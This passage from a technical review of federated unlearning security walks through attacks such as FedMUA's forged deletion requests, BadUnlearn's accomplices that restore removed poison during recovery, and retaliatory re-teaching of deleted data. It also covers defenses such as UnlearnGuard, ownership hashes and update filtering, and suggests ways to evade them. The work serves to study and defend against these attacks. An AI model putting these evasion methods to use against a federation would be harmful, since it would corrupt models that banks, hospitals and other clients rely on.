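| Non-IID | Average of both | 70% | 49% | 84% |

Unlearning without an attack caused few of these errors, at most 8% on average for any dataset. Overall accuracy also barely changed, so a server that tests only overall accuracy would not notice a problem. With evenly spread data, accuracy went from 87.71% to 87.72% on Purchase, from 97.18% to 97.03% on MNIST and from 82.29% to 81.50% on CIFAR-10.

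Robust aggregation made little difference. With evenly spread data, the attack succeeded 92% of the time under plain averaging and 88% under both the median and Krum. KNOT's retraining did not help either, probably because the attacker stays in the federation and supplies one of the updates the server uses to rebuild the model.

Some of the results are weaker than they look. With non-IID data, KNOT's Purchase model was only about 60% accurate on a two-class task, so its predictions were fragile before any attack. In the test closest to the banking example, which used a real credit-score dataset, FedMUA succeeded 55% of the time and the model was about 56% accurate. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on the image dataset CIFAR-100, and Chen and colleagues suggest that numerical and categorical features are harder to manipulate than images.

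FedMUA's success depends heavily on the number of attackers. A single attacker among 20 clients succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% of the time on MNIST, while four attackers succeeded about 80% of the time on average. When Chen and colleagues kept two attackers and added honest clients, the success rate stayed high up to 20 clients and then declined. They report a sharp drop at 60 clients, where attackers make up about 3% of the federation, although their description of the experiment lists only 20 to 50 clients. FedMUA is therefore mainly a threat to small federations of organisations, because on a network of phones an attacker would need a very large number of accounts to control even 3%.

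### What the attacker has to know

Chen and colleagues call FedMUA a black-box attack and assume that the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights of the global model. Their method contradicts this assumption. They describe each client as downloading the global model and training its own copy, and the attacker needs access to the weights to calculate the gradients and Hessian in the influence formula. The attacker does not need the other clients' training data or local models.

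The attack requires the model's weights, which a bank in the federation receives anyway. An outsider who can only query the finished model could not attack this way. Finding 100 influential records took 16 to 63 seconds on one graphics card, and altering them took about a tenth of a second.

The attacker also needs the victim's record, a demanding requirement that the paper discusses only briefly. Both the influence formula and the alteration use $x_t$ itself, so knowing the customer's name is not enough. In the main experiments, $\epsilon$ was as large as the distance between the two records, which allowed the attacker to turn its own record into a copy of the victim's. When $\epsilon$ was 60% of that distance, the attack's success rate under FedEraser fell to about 67% on Purchase, 62% on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10. A rival bank might know most of the features of a customer who has accounts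 at both banks, but a hospital probably would not know those of a patient it has never treated.

If the attacker uses the full allowance, the features of the record it started from no longer matter much, because they end up equal to the victim's. This makes it less clear what the influence functions contribute. Choosing records at random and then altering them worked far less well, with almost no success on MNIST and at most about 20% on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap may arise because randomly chosen records have mixed labels. An attacker might get similar results by choosing records with a suitable label, without calculating any influence.

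### Shrinking unusually large updates

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent larger updates than honest ones in the first rounds of unlearning. Their defence measures the size of each update, uses the interquartile range to flag outliers, and multiplies them by a factor $\lambda$, such as 0.1.

The interquartile range is the gap between the lower quartile $Q_1$ and the upper quartile $Q_3$, which enclose the middle half of the values. The usual rule flags values above $Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$. If eight clients send updates of sizes 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 20, the quartiles are 5 and 7.5 and the limit is 11.25, so the server flags only the last update and shrinks it from 20 to 2. But the paper describes the rule as flagging everything above the upper quartile. Applied literally, that would also shrink the honest update of size 8, and it would flag about a quarter of the clients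 in every round even if none were malicious.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Two alternative defenses did much worse in the same tests. Adversarial training, which trains the model on manipulated records, left the success rate at 65%, and an anomaly detector called FADngs reduced the success rate by only 20% on average.

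An attacker who knows the rule could keep its updates just under the limit. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but their CIFAR-10 result suggests that it would work. More than half of the attacks succeeded even when the server cut flagged updates to a tenth, and reducing an update from 20 to 11 should weaken an attack less. The weak effect of Krum and the median also suggests this, because both should discard updates that clearly stand out.

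A different attack also shows the limits of checking size. The malicious client in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* submits data to learn the server's hidden sums. A detector set to flag about 1% of honest messages caught fabricated matrices, which were up to 298,000 times larger than its limit, but it caught only 13 of 1,040 messages that the attacker built from its own images.

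Chen and colleagues tested the defence only with evenly spread data, where honest updates are of similar size. With non-IID data, the rule could flag an honest client with unusual data, such as a cancer centre, and, like the median, discard some of its knowledge. If the centre's update carries out a genuine deletion request, the defence would also leave part of the patient's influence in the model.

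### Requests that lower accuracy for others

An attacker that wants to cause general damage may not need to forge a request, because some unlearning methods harm uninvolved clients even when every request is honest. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested clients that held images of the same classes from different sources, such as handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. One client asked the server to forget a class. When the server set the neurons most active for that class to zero, accuracy on the class fell to 0% for every client in the digit task, and overall accuracy fell from 94.09% to 87.16%. In a task that combined CIFAR-10 with larger photographs, overall accuracy fell from 90.88% to 73.66%.

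Retraining only the requesting client did less damage, but in the photograph task one uninvolved client's accuracy on the class still fell by 26%. Other clients improved, in one case from 60% to 73.33%, so the effect on a given client is hard to predict. Huang, Wu and colleagues did not study attackers, but the neuron-zeroing result means that a client could ruin every client's accuracy on a class with a request that looks ordinary.

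Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedShard*, turned such side effects into an attack. Malicious clients join the federation, train on data similar to the victims' and then withdraw, hoping that the server will remove knowledge that the victims still need. The extended version of *FedShard* (2025) describes the test. The researchers split CIFAR-10 by label, gave one part to 48 clients and the other to 16, and let all 16 withdraw. They then counted the clients whose model had suffered:

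| Unlearning method | Clients damaged |
|---|---|
| FedEraser | 20.83% |
| RapidRetrain | 22.91% |
| FedRecovery | 28.50% |
| Retraining, FATS and FedShard | 0% |

RapidRetrain speeds up retraining with an approximation. FedRecovery, a different method from FedRecover, removes a client's influence and adds noise. FATS and FedShard are exact methods. FedShard trains small groups of clients separately, merges them in stages and saves the models along the way. When a client withdraws, the server retrains only the groups that contained that client.

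The test does not quite match the attack it is meant to represent. All 16 clients with the second set of labels, a quarter of the federation, withdrew at once, which is a lot for an attacker to control. No clients with similar data remained, so the damage fell on clients with different labels. The appendix does not specify how much accuracy a client had to lose to count as harmed. Still, the difference between approximate and exact methods is clear, and it reverses the pattern with BadFU, where exact retraining helped the attacker most.

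One client's withdrawal can also lead others to withdraw. Wen and colleagues modelled clients that leave when their lost accuracy plus the cost of unlearning outweighs what the model is still worth to them. After five of the 16 clients withdrew, FedEraser and RapidRetrain caused more clients to leave, but the retraining methods did not. An attacker could try to start such a chain with a few withdrawals.

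Two studies address how unlearning affects the remaining clients. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) tested a pruning method by removing two, four, six and eight of ten clients. Fairness among the remaining clients stayed close to that of retraining until eight had left. In *Jellyfish* (2026), each remaining client tests the new model on its own data and can ask the server for a repair if accuracy has fallen by more than a threshold. This could limit broad damage, but it would miss FedMUA, which changes too few predictions to reach such a threshold. A malicious client could also request unnecessary repairs unless the server can verify the reported accuracy.

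*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most severe damage, in experiments on a single server. The attacker requests deletion of images that were never in the training data. The attack simulates the unlearning, measures the resulting error on the remaining data and adjusts the pixels of the forged images to increase that error. Requests to delete at most 100 forged images, which looked like ordinary training images, reduced accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. An attacker who could only query the model's error still reduced accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%.

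These results apply to gradient ascent and two variants of it. Federated clients have the model's weights, so they could prepare the stronger version of the attack. If the departing client runs gradient ascent itself, it could send the server a damaged model instead of forging images.

Measuring accuracy may also fail to reveal an attack. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), another study outside federated learning, presents crafted deletion requests that distort a model's confidence but leave its predicted labels unchanged. A hospital that sends only uncertain cases to a specialist could then overlook patients without any change in the model's measured accuracy.

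### Checking that the records existed

A server can require each client to commit to its data before training. The client computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel or digit changes, and sends the server the list of hashes. It mixes a secret random number into each hash so that the server cannot identify a record by guessing. To request a deletion, the client must specify hashes on the list. The server then crosses them off so that the client cannot delete the same record twice.

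Researchers have designed similar lists for single servers. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) commits to one set of hashed training records and another of hashed deleted records. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a scheme that moves a record's hash from the training list to the deletion list and summarises each list in a single root hash. Anyone with the record and a short chain of other hashes can recompute the root and confirm that the record is on the deletion list. These systems let data owners check the server, so a federation would have to adapt them to let the server check data owners' requests. Nguyen and colleagues propose a shared log, run by the service provider and one or two clients, that holds signed deletion requests and hashes of model updates. The log would at least make it hard for a client to deny later that it had made a request.

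Such a list stops a client from inventing records after training. In the four-record example, the server would reject the 14 because the list has no hash for it, provided that the client must prove the value behind the hash. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* likewise recommends that servers verify ownership and reject duplicates, which would block fabricated deletions and repeated submissions.

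A FedMUA attacker could get past the list by naming its original records, whose hashes match, and then computing the update from the altered versions. The server can check the hashes but cannot verify that the update came from the records they match. Preventing this requires a cryptographic proof that the client computed the update from the committed records. Even then, the client could have committed to fabricated records from the start, including copies of the victim's.

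Requiring an exact hash can also block honest clients. A hospital that has since compressed its scans can no longer produce a matching hash, although its patients still have the right to erasure. Huang, Liu and colleagues tried six less strict checks on a single server, including direct comparison of pixels and hashes that change little when an image changes slightly. These checks worked fairly well against crude forgeries. When the attacker kept its changes small, most performed worse than chance, because the forged images were closer to the originals than honest clients' JPEG copies were.

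The better proposed solution was to ignore the submitted image and unlearn the most similar one in the stored training data. A federated server doesn't store the training images, so the suspected client would have to do the search.

Even a perfect ownership check can't prevent a client from choosing its own genuine records in a way that harms the model. BadFU relies on such a choice, and the choice can also lower accuracy more generally. When Huang, Liu and colleagues tried 3,000 random selections of ten genuine CIFAR-10 records, unlearning the worst one by gradient ascent raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection. Exact unlearning was more sensitive to the choice when the request covered many records.

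The remaining clients can catch some of what these checks miss. In the banking example, the rival bank has its customer's record and both versions of the model. Before accepting the new version, it could run both on all its customers and investigate any rating that changed sharply. This would not identify the attacker, and some ratings also change after honest unlearning, but the bank could hold back a suspicious downgrade before it affected the customer.

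## Clients that bring removed poison back during recovery

An expelled poisoner's accomplices can put the poison back if they are among the clients that help rebuild the model. The attacker needs two groups of clients. The first poisons the model during training until the server catches and removes the group. The second behaves honestly during training, so the server has no reason to suspect it, and attacks only in the recovery rounds.

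*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, January 2025) introduced this attack, called BadUnlearn. Its main target was FedRecover (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a recovery method designed to spare clients most of the work of retraining.

### How FedRecover rebuilds a model

FedRecover starts again from the initial model and runs as many rounds as the original training, but the server works out most of the clients' updates itself. During training it saves every global model $\bar w_t$ and every client's update $\bar g_t$. After the removal it replays the rounds without the expelled clients. The rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ soon differs from the stored one, so the server has to correct each stored update:

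$$\hat g_t = \bar g_t + H_t\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

An update here is a gradient, or slope, and the server moves the model against the average gradient. The correction is the Hessian $H_t$, the same kind of curvature measure as in FedMUA, multiplied by the difference between the two models.

This correction solves the problem in the earlier five-client example, where the four honest clients' stored updates in the second round were zero. In the replay, the parameter is 0.5 instead of 1. The slope changes by 1 for each unit change in the parameter, so the server estimates each honest update as $0 + 1 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.5$. The server then moves the parameter by half of that in the opposite direction and reaches 0.75, exactly the result of retraining.

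A neural network's Hessian is far too large to calculate, since a million weights would give it a trillion entries. The server instead uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the correction from earlier rounds. Suppose a model has one weight, and in an earlier round the rebuilt and stored models differed by 0.2 while a client's new and stored updates differed by 0.3. The curvature is then about 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, so if the models now differ by 0.4, the update should change by 0.6.

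The server can make such comparisons only if clients sometimes compute their real updates on the rebuilt model. With its default settings, FedRecover asks for these exact updates on four occasions:

- from all clients in the first 20 rounds, to give L-BFGS something to work from
- from all clients in every tenth round after that, to stop errors from building up
- from a single client whenever any entry in its estimated update is unusually large
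- from all clients in the last five rounds, because ending on an estimate can leave the model unstable.

Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests total 222 per client, or 11% of the rounds. This is consistent with the 88.5% to 88.9% savings per client that Cao and colleagues measured in one test.

FedRecover worked well once the server had removed all the attackers. In a test on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that succeeded every time, even though the server used the trimmed mean. FedRecover and retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and left a test error of 7%. Replaying the stored updates without correction produced a model that did little better than guessing.

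Cao and colleagues also tested FedRecover when the server misses some attackers, who then repeat their original attack whenever the server asks for an exact update. When the server missed up to half of the attackers, FedRecover was about as accurate as retraining with those attackers present, except under plain averaging when the server missed 40% or more. In a test with the trimmed mean, backdoor attackers also failed when they enlarged their updates to make up for their expelled partners. Cao and colleagues attributed this resistance to the small number of exact rounds.

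These tests were easier than the BadUnlearn experiments in two ways. First, a smaller share of the remaining clients was hostile. The tests on MNIST used 20 attackers by default, so missing half of them leaves ten attackers among the 90 remaining clients, or 11%, compared with 20% in the BadUnlearn experiments. Second, the missed attackers kept using their old attack, and none tried to steer the rebuilt model towards a particular target.

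### How BadUnlearn uses the exact rounds

The server sent every client the poisoned model during training, so an accomplice already has a copy of the model it wants to restore. Whenever the server asks for an exact update, the accomplice sends one that moves the rebuilt model towards the poisoned one.

Suppose one of the four remaining clients in the example is an accomplice, and the server asks for exact updates when the rebuilt parameter stands at 0.5. The three honest clients each send −0.5. The accomplice sends −6.5 to return the parameter to 1.5, where the poisoned model ended. The average is now −2, and the server subtracts half of that from the parameter, which restores the poisoned value of 1.5 in a single round.

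The honest clients would pull the parameter down again in later rounds, so the accomplice has to keep attacking. FedRecover makes this easier by ending with five exact rounds, in which the accomplice can undo whatever the honest clients have repaired. A false update probably also does damage between exact rounds, because the server feeds it into L-BFGS to estimate the accomplice's next updates. If those estimates become unusually large, the server asks the accomplice for another exact update, which gives the accomplice an extra chance to attack.

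The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the attack does not quite describe this. The attackers choose their updates to minimise

$$\lVert w^{\#} - A(g_1,\dots,g_n)\rVert$$

where $w^{\#}$ is the old poisoned model and $A$ is the server's aggregation rule, such as the average or the median. The first term is a model and the second is an update. The server does not adopt the aggregated update as its new model but multiplies it by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts it from the current one. In the example, an aggregated update equal to the old model would be 1.5, which would move the parameter from 0.5 to −0.25, away from the target. To land on the old model, the attackers need

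$$A(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \frac{w_t - w^{\#}}{\eta}$$

which gives the −2 calculated above.

The printed formula would make sense if clients sent whole models, as in federated averaging, instead of gradients. Each attacker would then return a slightly altered copy of the poisoned model. Wang and colleagues describe the malicious updates this way, as $w^{\#} + \epsilon\psi$, where $\psi$ points each weight towards zero and the attacker finds $\epsilon$ by trial and error. But they define updates as gradients everywhere else. The preprint has only one version and links to no code, and their conference poster repeats the formula. Anyone who wants to reproduce the attack should ask for the code first.

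The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003, so returning to the old model in one round would require an aggregated update more than 3,000 times as large as the gap between the two models. Such an update would be easy to detect, so a careful attacker would have to spread the change over many rounds.

### Results on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested BadUnlearn only on MNIST, with 100 clients and moderately non-IID data. In the main experiment, 20 clients damaged the model during training with the Trim attack, which crafts updates to lower overall accuracy. The server removed all 20 and started FedRecover with the other 80, 16 of which attacked during recovery. The attacker therefore controlled 36 of the original 100 clients. The table shows the share of test images that each model misclassified.

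| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Retraining, no further attack | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

After BadUnlearn, the errors are almost the same as the poisoned model's, which is good evidence that the attack restores the old model rather than just causing new damage. Two other results support this. When nobody had poisoned the original training, BadUnlearn had nothing to restore, and FedRecover's error stayed at 0.06 or 0.07. When the 16 accomplices used the Trim attack during recovery instead, the error rose only to 0.06 with the average, 0.15 with the median and 0.16 with the trimmed mean. So FedRecover resists the kind of attack Cao and colleagues tried.

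The median would have stopped the accomplice in the example, where three honest clients sent identical updates. With non-IID data, honest updates are spread out. A fifth of the clients can shift the median towards one edge of that spread in every exact round, and these small shifts may add up. In this experiment, the median had also let through more of the original poison than the average had.

Even without accomplices, FedRecover performed worse here than in its original evaluation. With the trimmed mean, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.06 for retraining, whereas Cao and colleagues had found the two methods about equally accurate. The attack therefore accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.23 error in that row.

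BadUnlearn can also restore a backdoor. Under plain averaging, the removed clients' backdoor had a success rate of 99%. FedRecover reduced it to zero without interference, but it returned to 98% when the accomplices were present. After BadUnlearn, the rate was only 2% under the median and 3% under the trimmed mean. But the backdoor had never taken hold under either rule, with a success rate of just 1% in the model the attackers had tried to poison, so these low rates are not evidence that robust aggregation stops the attack. A fair test would start from a backdoor that had succeeded against the trimmed mean, like the one with 40 attackers in the study by Cao and colleagues.

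The attacker needs little inside knowledge. The main results assume that it sees every client's updates and knows the aggregation rule. When it saw only its own clients' updates and assumed that the server used the median, whatever rule it actually used, FedRecover's error was still 0.22 with the average, 0.38 with the median and 0.23 with the trimmed mean.

Recovery under BadUnlearn sometimes produced a worse model than the one it replaced. FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, filters out suspicious ones and adds noise, had kept out almost all of the original poison, leaving an error of 0.06, but after recovery the error was 0.21. The error also rose from 0.10 to 0.16 with Krum and from 0.13 to 0.19 with Bulyan, a related rule. Wang and colleagues do not report how FedRecover performs with these rules when nobody attacks, so some of the damage may come from FedRecover itself. When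 accomplices made up half of the remaining clients, the error reached 0.89, which is about as bad as guessing among ten digits.

Exact unlearning does not solve the problem either. FATS, an exact method, had an error of 0.25 under BadUnlearn, and a method called TFUA had an error of 0.22. Both need the remaining clients to train. Wang and colleagues did not test BadUnlearn against full retraining. Retraining requires exact updates in every round, so accomplices would have about nine times as many chances to bring the poison back as under FedRecover's schedule. But they would also have to outweigh the honest clients' updates each time, so the net effect is uncertain.

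### UnlearnGuard's two filters

To counter BadUnlearn, Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard. It estimates updates as FedRecover does, but without the fixed schedule of corrections. All clients send exact updates in the first five rounds. After that, the server requests an exact update from a client only if its own estimate for that client fails a filter. UnlearnGuard has two versions, which differ in their filter.

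The distance version compares the estimate with the client's stored updates from the current round and the $r$ rounds before it, where $r$ is 5 by default:

$$\max_{a}\lVert \hat g_t - \bar g_a\rVert \;\le\; \max_{a,b}\lVert \bar g_a - \bar g_b\rVert$$

The left side is the distance from the estimate to the stored update furthest from it. The right side is the largest distance between any two stored updates. If a client's stored updates for a single weight are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the largest distance between them is 0.5. An estimate of 1.3 passes because it is 0.3 away from the furthest update, 1.0, but an estimate of 1.6 fails because it is 0.6 away from that update.

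The direction version is meant to check whether the estimate points the same way as the client's earlier updates. It uses the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

$$\max_{a}\cos(\hat g_t,\bar g_a) \;\le\; \max_{a,b}\cos(\bar g_a,\bar g_b)$$

If the estimate passes, the server rescales it to the median length of the stored updates.

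The inequality in this condition is printed the wrong way round. Similar updates have a small distance but a large cosine, so replacing the distance with the cosine should have reversed the inequality. As printed, the condition rejects estimates for being too similar to past updates and accepts those that point the opposite way. Suppose a client's stored updates point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, so that the largest cosine between two different updates is 0.94. An estimate at 20 degrees fails because it matches a stored update exactly, which gives a cosine of 1. An estimate at 200 degrees passes, although it points the opposite way, because its largest cosine is −0.94.

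There is a second problem. The formula does not require $a$ and $b$ to be different rounds, and the cosine between an update and itself is 1. If the server allows this comparison, the right side is always 1, and every estimate passes. A sensible correction would be

$$\min_{a}\cos(\hat g_t,\bar g_a) \;\ge\; \min_{a,b}\cos(\bar g_a,\bar g_b)$$

which accepts the estimate at 20 degrees and rejects the one at 200. The poster repeats the original condition, so only the code could show what Wang and colleagues tested.

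Both versions did well in the experiments. The table shows the test error when attackers used the Trim attack during training and then either BadUnlearn or an adaptive attack during recovery. The adaptive attacker knows the other clients' updates, the aggregation rule and the filter.

| Aggregation rule | Distance version, BadUnlearn | Distance version, adaptive attack | Direction version, BadUnlearn | Direction version, adaptive attack |
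|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The direction version's errors are close to those of retraining without accomplices, which were 0.05 to 0.07. Both versions also kept the success rate of a returning backdoor at 1% or below. The adaptive attack was no stronger overall than BadUnlearn, so someone who knows the filter may be able to mount a stronger one.

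It isn't clear that the filters are responsible for this success. They check only the server's estimates, not the updates that clients send. If an estimate fails, the server asks the client for an exact update and uses it, although the pseudocode suggests that the direction version may rescale it first. An accomplice could try to exploit this by sending false updates in the first five rounds to distort the server's later estimates of its updates. Those estimates might then fail the filter, and the server would ask the accomplice for more updates.

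A simpler explanation for the good results is that UnlearnGuard gives the accomplices fewer chances to attack. If the direction filter accepts everything, the server never contacts the clients after the fifth round and estimates their updates in all 1,995 remaining rounds. But Cao and colleagues found that accuracy suffers when corrections are too far apart, so it would be surprising if this version were more accurate than FedRecover even without an attack. Either the code uses a different condition or the rescaling accounts for much of the accuracy. The number of exact updates the server requested would help to settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

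UnlearnGuard needed up to 200 GB of storage in these experiments, as FedRecover did in its own. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, that is about 1 MB per stored update. Cao and colleagues estimate that storing updates from a million clients over 100 rounds each would take about 100 TB, even for a small image classifier. A data centre can store that much, but keeping every client's updates is also in tension with the legal right to erasure.

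### What UnlearnGuard's guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues describe UnlearnGuard as provably robust. Their theorem limits how far the rebuilt model $\hat w_t$ can be from the model $w_t$ that retraining would have produced by the same round:

$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t\rVert \le \rho^t\,\lVert \hat w_0 - w_0\rVert + \frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\eta M, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

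- Each client's error is strongly convex and smooth, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$ everywhere.
- The server's estimate of an update is never off by more than $M$.
- The learning rate $\eta$ is no larger than $1/\mu$ or $1/L$.
- The server has detected all malicious clients during training.

If both models start from the same weights, the first term is zero. As the rounds continue, $\rho^t$ shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches $\eta M/(1-\rho)$. Since $1-\rho^2 = \eta\mu$, this can be rewritten as

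$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\rho} = \frac{(1+\rho)\,M}{\mu}$$

For small steps, $\rho$ is close to 1, so the remaining gap can be as large as about $2M/\mu$. If estimates are off by at most 0.01 and the curvature is at least 0.1, the gap can reach about 0.2. Taking smaller steps does not reduce it, because each step then corrects less of the earlier damage as well as adding less new damage. Only better estimates or a more sharply curved error surface would help. The theorem gives no bound for neural networks, because their error surfaces are not strongly convex.

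The theorem also assumes that the server has detected every malicious client, so that none remain after the removal. This excludes BadUnlearn, which needs malicious clients that are still present. Accomplices that behave honestly throughout training give the server nothing to detect, so the assumption fails in the case that UnlearnGuard is supposed to handle.

The proof treats every exact update as the client's true gradient, so it would not work even if the assumption were read more generously, as covering only clients that attacked during training. Allowing for accomplices would require another term. If they have a combined weight of $\alpha$ in the average and each can falsify its update by up to $B$, the same steps lead to a gap of about $2(M+\alpha B)/\mu$. Plain averaging does not limit $B$, so the bound is useful only if the server also limits the size of the updates it accepts.

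The theorem does not protect against this attack, as FedRecover's case confirms. Cao and colleagues had proved the same bound for FedRecover with plain averaging, also assuming that the server had detected every malicious client, but BadUnlearn still raised FedRecover's error to 0.24 under plain averaging. UnlearnGuard's filters do not appear in the bound, since the theorem assumes that the estimates are accurate to within $M$. The evidence for UnlearnGuard's robustness is therefore the experiments on MNIST.

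### Other recovery methods

Other recovery methods try to reduce storage or the number of rounds, which also changes how much the server depends on the remaining clients.

An early example is Crab, by Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. The server stores only the rounds in which the model changed most and, from those rounds, only the updates that agreed best with the overall result. In the experiments, this was 60% of rounds and 70% of clients, or 42% of all updates. After removing the attackers, the server goes back to the latest stored model that they had not yet influenced much. When training lasted 40 rounds, this model came from around the fifth to seventh round if attackers were few, and from the second or third if they made up half of the clients. The remaining clients then train in every recovery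 round, and the server combines the direction of their new updates with the length of the stored ones, as in FedEraser.

Crab also has a proved bound on how far its recovered model can be from a retrained one. The proof does not need strong convexity, but the bound grows with the number of rounds, so it becomes less informative the longer recovery takes. Jiang and colleagues ran the recovery with honest clients only. Crab may still have some protection against accomplices, because an accomplice can choose only the direction of its new update. The server takes the update's length from a time when that client was behaving honestly.

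*FedUP* needs only the clients' models from the last round before the removal. The server averages the attackers' models and the honest clients' models separately, then finds large weights where the two averages differ most. It sets these to zero in the honest average, and the remaining clients train for a few more rounds to recover lost accuracy. In backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, the server removed 3% to 12% of the weights in the affected layers. The share of the attackers' data to which the model gave their false labels fell from 73–93% to 2–5%. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining.

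So few rounds leave an accomplice little time. But FedUP assumes that the clients in those rounds are honest, and its design could help a dishonest one. The accomplice can compare the model it receives with the previous one to see which weights the server set to zero. It also has their old values, and FedUP allows these weights to grow back. An accomplice that had poisoned its last update would interfere earlier, because the server would include its model in the honest average and might then miss weights it needs to set to zero.

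FedUP defends against attackers who repeatedly trigger unlearning to disrupt training. After each removal, the server waits a minimum number of rounds, for instance ten, and then removes all the attackers detected in the meantime at once. This saves work, but an accomplice that attacks immediately after a removal could keep its influence in the model until the waiting period ends.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, which subtracts the attackers' influence from the poisoned model. The server averages each removed client's last ten updates, uses a small set of clean data to adjust this average in the direction that would do the most harm, and subtracts the result. It repeats this for ten rounds while the remaining clients train as usual, then runs 40 rounds of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after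 a Trim attack rose from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. A backdoor's success rate fell from 88.2% to 1.3%.

FAUN took 124 seconds on MNIST, while retraining took 406 and FedRecover 790. FedRecover reduces the clients' work, but in this test the server's calculations took longer than the client work they replaced. FAUN depends on the remaining clients in all 50 rounds, so any accomplices among them would have a chance to attack in every round. The experiments included no accomplices, because the server removed all six attackers and continued with 14 honest clients.

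| Method | What the remaining clients do | Main result | Hostile clients in its recovery tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover (2022) | Send exact updates in about 11% of rounds | Backdoor success from 100% to 1% on MNIST | Yes, repeating their old attack |
| Crab (2024) | Train in every recovery round | 93.6% accuracy on MNIST after a Trim attack in the FAUN experiments, against 97.8% for retraining | None |
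| UnlearnGuard (2025) | Send exact updates in five rounds, then only when an estimate fails the filter | Error of 0.06 to 0.14 on MNIST under BadUnlearn | Yes, with BadUnlearn and an adaptive attack |
| FedUP (2025) | Train for a few rounds after pruning | Accuracy on backdoored data down to 2–5% on CIFAR-10 | None |
| FAUN (2026) | Train for 50 rounds | Backdoor success from 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 | None |

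More recent work has the same gap. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) studies which of the remaining clients should take part in unlearning, which would also determine how often an accomplice could attack. In its experiments, one of 64 clients flips its labels and the server removes that client, so no attacker remains.

### Checking the updates that clients send

A server that has stored its history can check the remaining clients more directly than UnlearnGuard does, because it already has an estimate of what each client should send. In an exact round, it could compare each client's update with that estimate and reject or shrink updates that are far off. FLDetector uses a similar method to find attackers during ordinary training. It predicts each client's next update from the client's history and flags clients that repeatedly deviate. An accomplice that behaved honestly during training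 would have left an honest history, so a sudden pull towards the old model should stand out.

This check is less reliable in the first few exact rounds, before the server has good estimates, and an accomplice might evade it by changing its updates gradually. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) also describes FLDetector as fragile when data are strongly non-IID or there are many attackers.

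FedTrident combines continuous detection with removal. It trains models that classify road surfaces from vehicle images, where an attacker might relabel uneven roads as smooth. In every round, the server examines the last layer of each client's model and filters out suspicious models. It also keeps a rating for each client, which falls after a bad result and rises after a good one. If the rating drops below a threshold, the server expels the client and unlearns its earlier contributions. Because the ratings continue after a removal, the server could catch an accomplice that starts attacking later. But the accomplice might first build up a high rating through good behaviour, which would delay its expulsion. FedTrident is also designed for attacks that change labels, whereas BadUnlearn manipulates updates directly.

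The server should also test the rebuilt model on clean data before releasing it. If the original poison lowered accuracy, its return is easy to notice, since the error would be around 0.24 instead of the 0.05 that retraining would give. A returning backdoor is much harder to find because the model can remain accurate on clean data. In the MNIST experiment with plain averaging, the rebuilt model had an error of 0.04, but the backdoor worked 98% of the time.

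If the server identifies the accomplices, it can remove them and run the recovery again. FedRecover can still use the honest clients' stored updates, so the second attempt takes no more work than the first. But the attacker may have kept more clients in reserve. A curious client can also use the same exchanges to re-teach the model data that an honest client asked to delete.

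## Remaining clients that reconstruct and re-teach deleted data

*Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client that opposes another client's withdrawal can undo it without accomplices or stored poison. The attacker compares the global models from before and after the unlearning, infers what kind of records the server removed, and generates similar ones. It then makes the model relearn them or perform badly on them. The attacker retaliates because unlearning interrupts training, takes up the remaining clients' computing time and may leave them with a worse model. Unlike BadUnlearn, which restores poison, this attack restores honest data that its owner wanted removed.

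The attacker needs only its own data, the model's architecture and the global models the server sends out, all of which every client has. It does not see other clients' updates or know which unlearning method the server uses, and it behaves honestly until the unlearning is over. It must know when unlearning ends, but many servers announce this, and the interruption in training is often visible anyway.

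### What two models reveal together

In the earlier example of a published average, four records have an average of 5, so their sum is 20. After one owner withdraws, the remaining three have an average of 4 and a sum of 12. Anyone who sees both averages and knows how many records each one covers can work out that the deleted value was 8, even though the server deleted the record perfectly and neither average reveals the value alone.

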